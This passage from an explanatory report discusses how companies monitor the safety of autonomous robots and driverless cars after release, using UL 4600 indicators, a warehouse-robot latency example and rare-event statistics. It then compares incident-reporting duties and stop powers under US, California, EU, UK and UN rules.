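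UL 4600 requires companies to record which version of the system produced each measurement and to consider whether they need different indicators after an update.

### From hazard to response in a warehouse

In one scenario from Negri's proposed design for warehouse robots, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. The table presents this scenario as an entry in a safety case. It follows *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which recommends that engineers specify the assumption, signal, threshold, response, deadline and responsible person for everything they monitor. The 100-millisecond limit is Negri's, and the other details are illustrative.

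| Part of the entry | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A moving robot hits a worker |
| Claim | The robot stops before it reaches anyone it detects |
| Assumption | At least 95% of stop commands go out within 100 milliseconds |
| Indicator | The delay that 95% of commands stay within, calculated for each zone every hour |
| Early warning | 70 milliseconds: engineers investigate within a day |
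| Breach | 100 milliseconds: software limits every robot in the zone to 1.5 metres per second within a minute |
| Authority | Only the site's safety manager can lift the limit |

A robot with the brakes of the cart described earlier needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second if the delay is 100 milliseconds. If the delay is 180 milliseconds, it is still moving at 0.8 metres per second after 1.2 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, it can stop within that distance even if the delay reaches 400 milliseconds, so limiting the robot to that speed gives engineers time to find the cause.

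They would then find that the safety case had treated the delay as independent of the number of robots. If the delay rises steadily between Negri's two figures, it reaches 70 milliseconds at about 29 robots and 100 at about 35. Negri's operational design domain allows 40 robots per zone, so the fleet could breach the assumption while staying within its approved conditions. The engineers could lower that limit to 30, install a faster system, or plan for a longer stopping distance. Each option also requires them to change the safety case.

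### Indicators that warn before anyone is hurt

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators, such as near misses or the processing delay in the warehouse, can reveal a problem earlier. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that no developer should release a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before correcting it. They say the developer of a new type of robot has a duty to respond to every incident, including near misses, because the robot's safety is so uncertain. Near misses are usually much more common than injuries, so engineers can often find and fix their causes before anyone is hurt. As the earlier calculation of detection delays showed, a doubled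 rate can be detected much sooner in frequent events than in rare ones.

This argument holds only if near misses and injuries have the same causes, and they may not. In US electric utilities, the rate of recordable injuries fell by about half over a decade while the death rate stayed roughly the same. UL 4600 therefore recommends that companies compare the risk predicted by their leading indicators with the harm that follows, and correct the indicators when the two differ.

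Fratrik and Nneji (2020) suggest that indicators should also show whether field data match what engineers expected. A sudden fall in emergency stops, for instance, needs investigation because it might mean that a warehouse has become safer or that the robots have stopped detecting people.

### Choosing a threshold

A single rule for every indicator rarely works. Negri's rule, for example, is to investigate any worsening above 5%. This is too sensitive for a delay that is normally 22 milliseconds, because it would trigger at about 23, far below the 100-millisecond limit. For hazard detection, the same rule is too lax. The robots must detect at least 98% of hazards, but the rule would not trigger until that share had fallen by 5%, to about 93%, when the robots would be missing more than three times as many hazards as the design allows.

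The threshold also has to cover the slowest stop commands, and an indicator based on 95% of commands leaves out the slowest 5%. Negri's design separately requires every command to go out within 150 milliseconds. But at that delay the robot needs 1.3 metres to stop, so a safety case that assumed 1.2 metres would be wrong for some stops.

For rare events, one incident is seldom enough to show that a claim is false. Koopman and Kane use the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that exactly meets this budget still has about a 10% chance of at least one incident in its first 10 million kilometres. Two incidents by then would be much stronger evidence of a problem, because a fleet that meets the budget has less than a 0.5% chance of having that many. Only someone with data from the whole fleet can make this judgement, so this kind of safety performance indicator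 can't work as an onboard safety monitor.

A long good record can make a new problem hard to see. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied software that detects traffic cones. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. If $r$ is the number found and $s$ the number missed, a standard estimate of the detection rate is

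$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

which gives 95.6%. If the software then missed 20 cones in a row, the estimate would fall only to 94.8%, although something would clearly be wrong.

Herd and Heinemann's method counts breaches over short periods. It lowers confidence in the claim as soon as breaches occur and restores it gradually when there are none. This makes the safety case respond faster, but the result no longer follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so an assessor can't read it as the chance that the claim is true. They demonstrated the method in a simulator, where the true number of cones is known. A car on the road would need another way to find the cones it missed, such as checking what it recorded a moment later, when it was closer.

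An indicator can also fail without anyone noticing. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a proposed specification for independent monitors on factory robots, warns that if a monitor learns what is normal while a robot is still starting up, its reference values may be so wrong that a check can never detect a problem. The robot will then appear to comply in the log.

Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If no leading indicator predicted an injury, engineers need better indicators. If an indicator is breached again before engineers have finished analysing the last breach, they are falling behind and should restrict the robots immediately. If breaches continue after a repair, as they did with Waymo's cars on freeways, the repair has not worked.

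### Who must report and who can stop the robots

UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The table compares the main legal routes as of December 2026. In all of them, the manufacturer or operator collects most of the data from its own robots, so the authorities depend on what it must report and what they think to ask for.

| Law | Status | What companies report | After a software update | Who can stop operation |
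|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | In force | Certain crashes and safety defects | No prior approval | NHTSA, mainly through recalls |
| California permit rules | In force, with some parts phased in during 2026 | Crashes, mileage, stranded cars and police notices | Prior approval only for listed changes | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Safety-relevant events in service | Approval may need extending | Vehicle authorities |
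| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Due to cover AI in machinery from August 2027 or later | Serious incidents, under Article 73 | New assessment after a substantial change | Market surveillance authorities |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Machines found to present a risk | New assessment after a substantial change | Market surveillance authorities |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 | Data that regulations and permits specify | Vehicle must still meet the authorisation standard | The transport secretary |
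| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, due to take effect in January 2027 | Performance in service | Depends on national law | National authorities |

#### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A company can install new driving software without asking the agency. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. Companies must also report crashes under the Standing General Order.

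Under this system, recalls are the main test of safety. Koopman (2025) objects in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* that a car can be "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and still not be acceptably safe, just as something can be free of poison without being fit to eat.

NHTSA plans to add tests of how driverless cars behave in traffic. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants objective requirements that manufacturers can check themselves, and hopes to finish them before the president's term ends in January 2029. It may miss that date. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and the agency had completed only six by 2022. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

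NHTSA's powers cover motor vehicles. A US employer must report a worker's death to the workplace-safety regulator within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, whether or not a robot was involved. But the employer has no general duty to report near misses or how many hours its robots work, so the regulator can't calculate a rate of robot-related injuries.

#### California's permits

In California, a company needs a permit to run a commercial driverless service on public roads. The DMV strengthened its rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For light vehicles, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the $3/r$ rule, 50,000 miles without a serious event support only the claim that such events happen less than about once every 17,000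 miles. The permit decision therefore has to rest mostly on the safety case, which the company must also submit.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to report every quarter how many miles each of its cars drove autonomously, and to give the DMV the full crash reports it sends to NHTSA. The DMV can therefore calculate crash rates, which it couldn't do from the federal reports alone. But the rules require only total miles, not miles by road type or software version, so a move from city streets to freeways could still distort the rates.

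The rules require companies to report fewer early warning signs after release than before it. A company applying for its first permit must report hard braking by its test cars over the previous 12 months. Its quarterly reports on cars in commercial service must include stranded cars but can omit hard braking. The DMV has also replaced reports of disengagements with reports of system failures. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites complaints that companies had to report many routine events unrelated to safety. That fits Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that disengagements are a poor indicator.

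Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can therefore learn of dangerous behaviour even when nobody is hurt. It can also demand details of every similar incident, including the software version.

A company needs approval before it adds a new area or type of road, removes a weather restriction, changes its operating hours, or raises a car's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Other software updates are not on the list, so an update like the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations, which changed the cars' predictions but not where they could drive, would probably not need approval.

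The DMV's power to stop cars is much stronger. It can limit where, when and how many cars operate, or require a person on board. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The company can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in place in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem, though the rules do not define how much data is enough.

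The April rules also opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union has sued over that change, CBS News reports in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. Robotaxi companies must separately meet the state utilities commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Neither set of rules applies to warehouse robots or drones.

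#### The European Union

The EU approves vehicle types before manufacturers can sell them. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for fully automated cars, vans, trucks and buses. As adopted in 2022, it requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. If an update affects the approved driving system, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval. Authorities can therefore examine changes that California's list leaves out, although the manufacturer first judges whether an update matters.

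Article 72 of the AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The company that supplies the system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the company to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A near miss does not count as a serious incident, so the company might include it in its own analysis without reporting it to the authorities.

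As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI safety components in machinery from August 2027. In 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A machine-learning system that detects people and stops a robot for them would probably count as a safety component. A learned policy that only decides how a robot arm grasps objects might not, if the arm has a separate conventional safety system. Article 72 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

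The Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, is more relevant to warehouse and factory robots. It requires safety systems that can change their own behaviour to record data about their safety decisions. This data must remain available for a year, and records of updates to safety software for five years. Authorities can request these records, but companies do not have to submit them routinely. A human supervisor must also be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely where this is relevant to their use.

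*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* points out that no published product-specific safety standard covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance, such as humanoids. This gap matters because cutting the power to a humanoid can make it fall on someone. The EU's new product-liability directive, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, gives companies another reason to keep good records. If a company fails to disclose evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

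#### The United Kingdom and the United Nations

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises each type of self-driving vehicle and makes one company responsible for keeping it safe. The vehicle must still meet the authorisation standard after every update. The government can demand data from companies, fine them, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It must also publish a yearly assessment of how authorised vehicles perform. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

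In 2025 the government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. The Act applies to road vehicles, so warehouse robots fall under general workplace-safety law.

The new UN rules for driverless vehicles could make national systems more alike. A UN official told Xinhua that the rules require audited safety management throughout a vehicle's life, and monitoring and reporting while it is in service (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). The official also said that the US, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and Canada had endorsed them. The rules are due to take effect in January 2027, according to an automated summary published with The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). National authorities will still have to apply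 them, and an endorsement does not by itself change how the US regulates its manufacturers. The rules cover only road vehicles, not other robots.

### Approval before release or release with monitoring

The argument for requiring approval before release is that mistakes in service can kill people who never agreed to take part in a test. A recall usually comes after the danger has appeared, and by then every robot in the fleet may have the same fault. An authority that grants permits can also demand evidence while the company still has a strong reason to provide it, and can act quickly if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

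Koopman and Wagner propose allowing the release of driverless cars once testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, provided that the developer then monitors the cars closely and fixes problems early. They argue that a developer can't be confident that the cars are safe enough without data from large-scale use, but can't justify large-scale use without that confidence. Waiting for certainty could also let human drivers cause deaths that the cars would have prevented.

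One argument for collecting field evidence is that rare dangers are a large part of the safety problem. Suppose a car can fail in 1,000 different situations, each occurring on average once every 10 billion miles. Together they would cause a failure about every 10 million miles. A test of 100 million miles would reveal about 10 of them, and fixing those would lower the failure rate by only 1%. No realistic test before approval could find the rest.

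However, monitoring after release would also find them slowly. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter about 20 such failures a year, so even perfect repairs would lower the rate by only about 2% a year. Monitoring works much better against a recurring fault, such as the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses. If most of the risk comes from rare, unrelated situations, a company can't expect updates to make an unsafe car safe within a reasonable time.

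Koopman and Wagner warn developers against lowering their initial standards in the expectation of fixing problems with later updates, and they consider a strong safety culture essential. But a regulator can't easily measure safety culture, and a company under commercial pressure may overestimate its own. A permit that limits area and fleet size gives the regulator some protection against that mistake, because the company has to show results before it can expand.

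The balance between checks before release and monitoring afterwards also depends on the robot. A warehouse operator can start with 10 robots in one closed zone, train everyone who works there, and record every near miss. A company that sells household robots has much less control over where they work and who is nearby, and may never learn about a near miss in someone's kitchen. The argument for relying on thorough checks beforehand, rather than on later monitoring, is therefore stronger for household robots.
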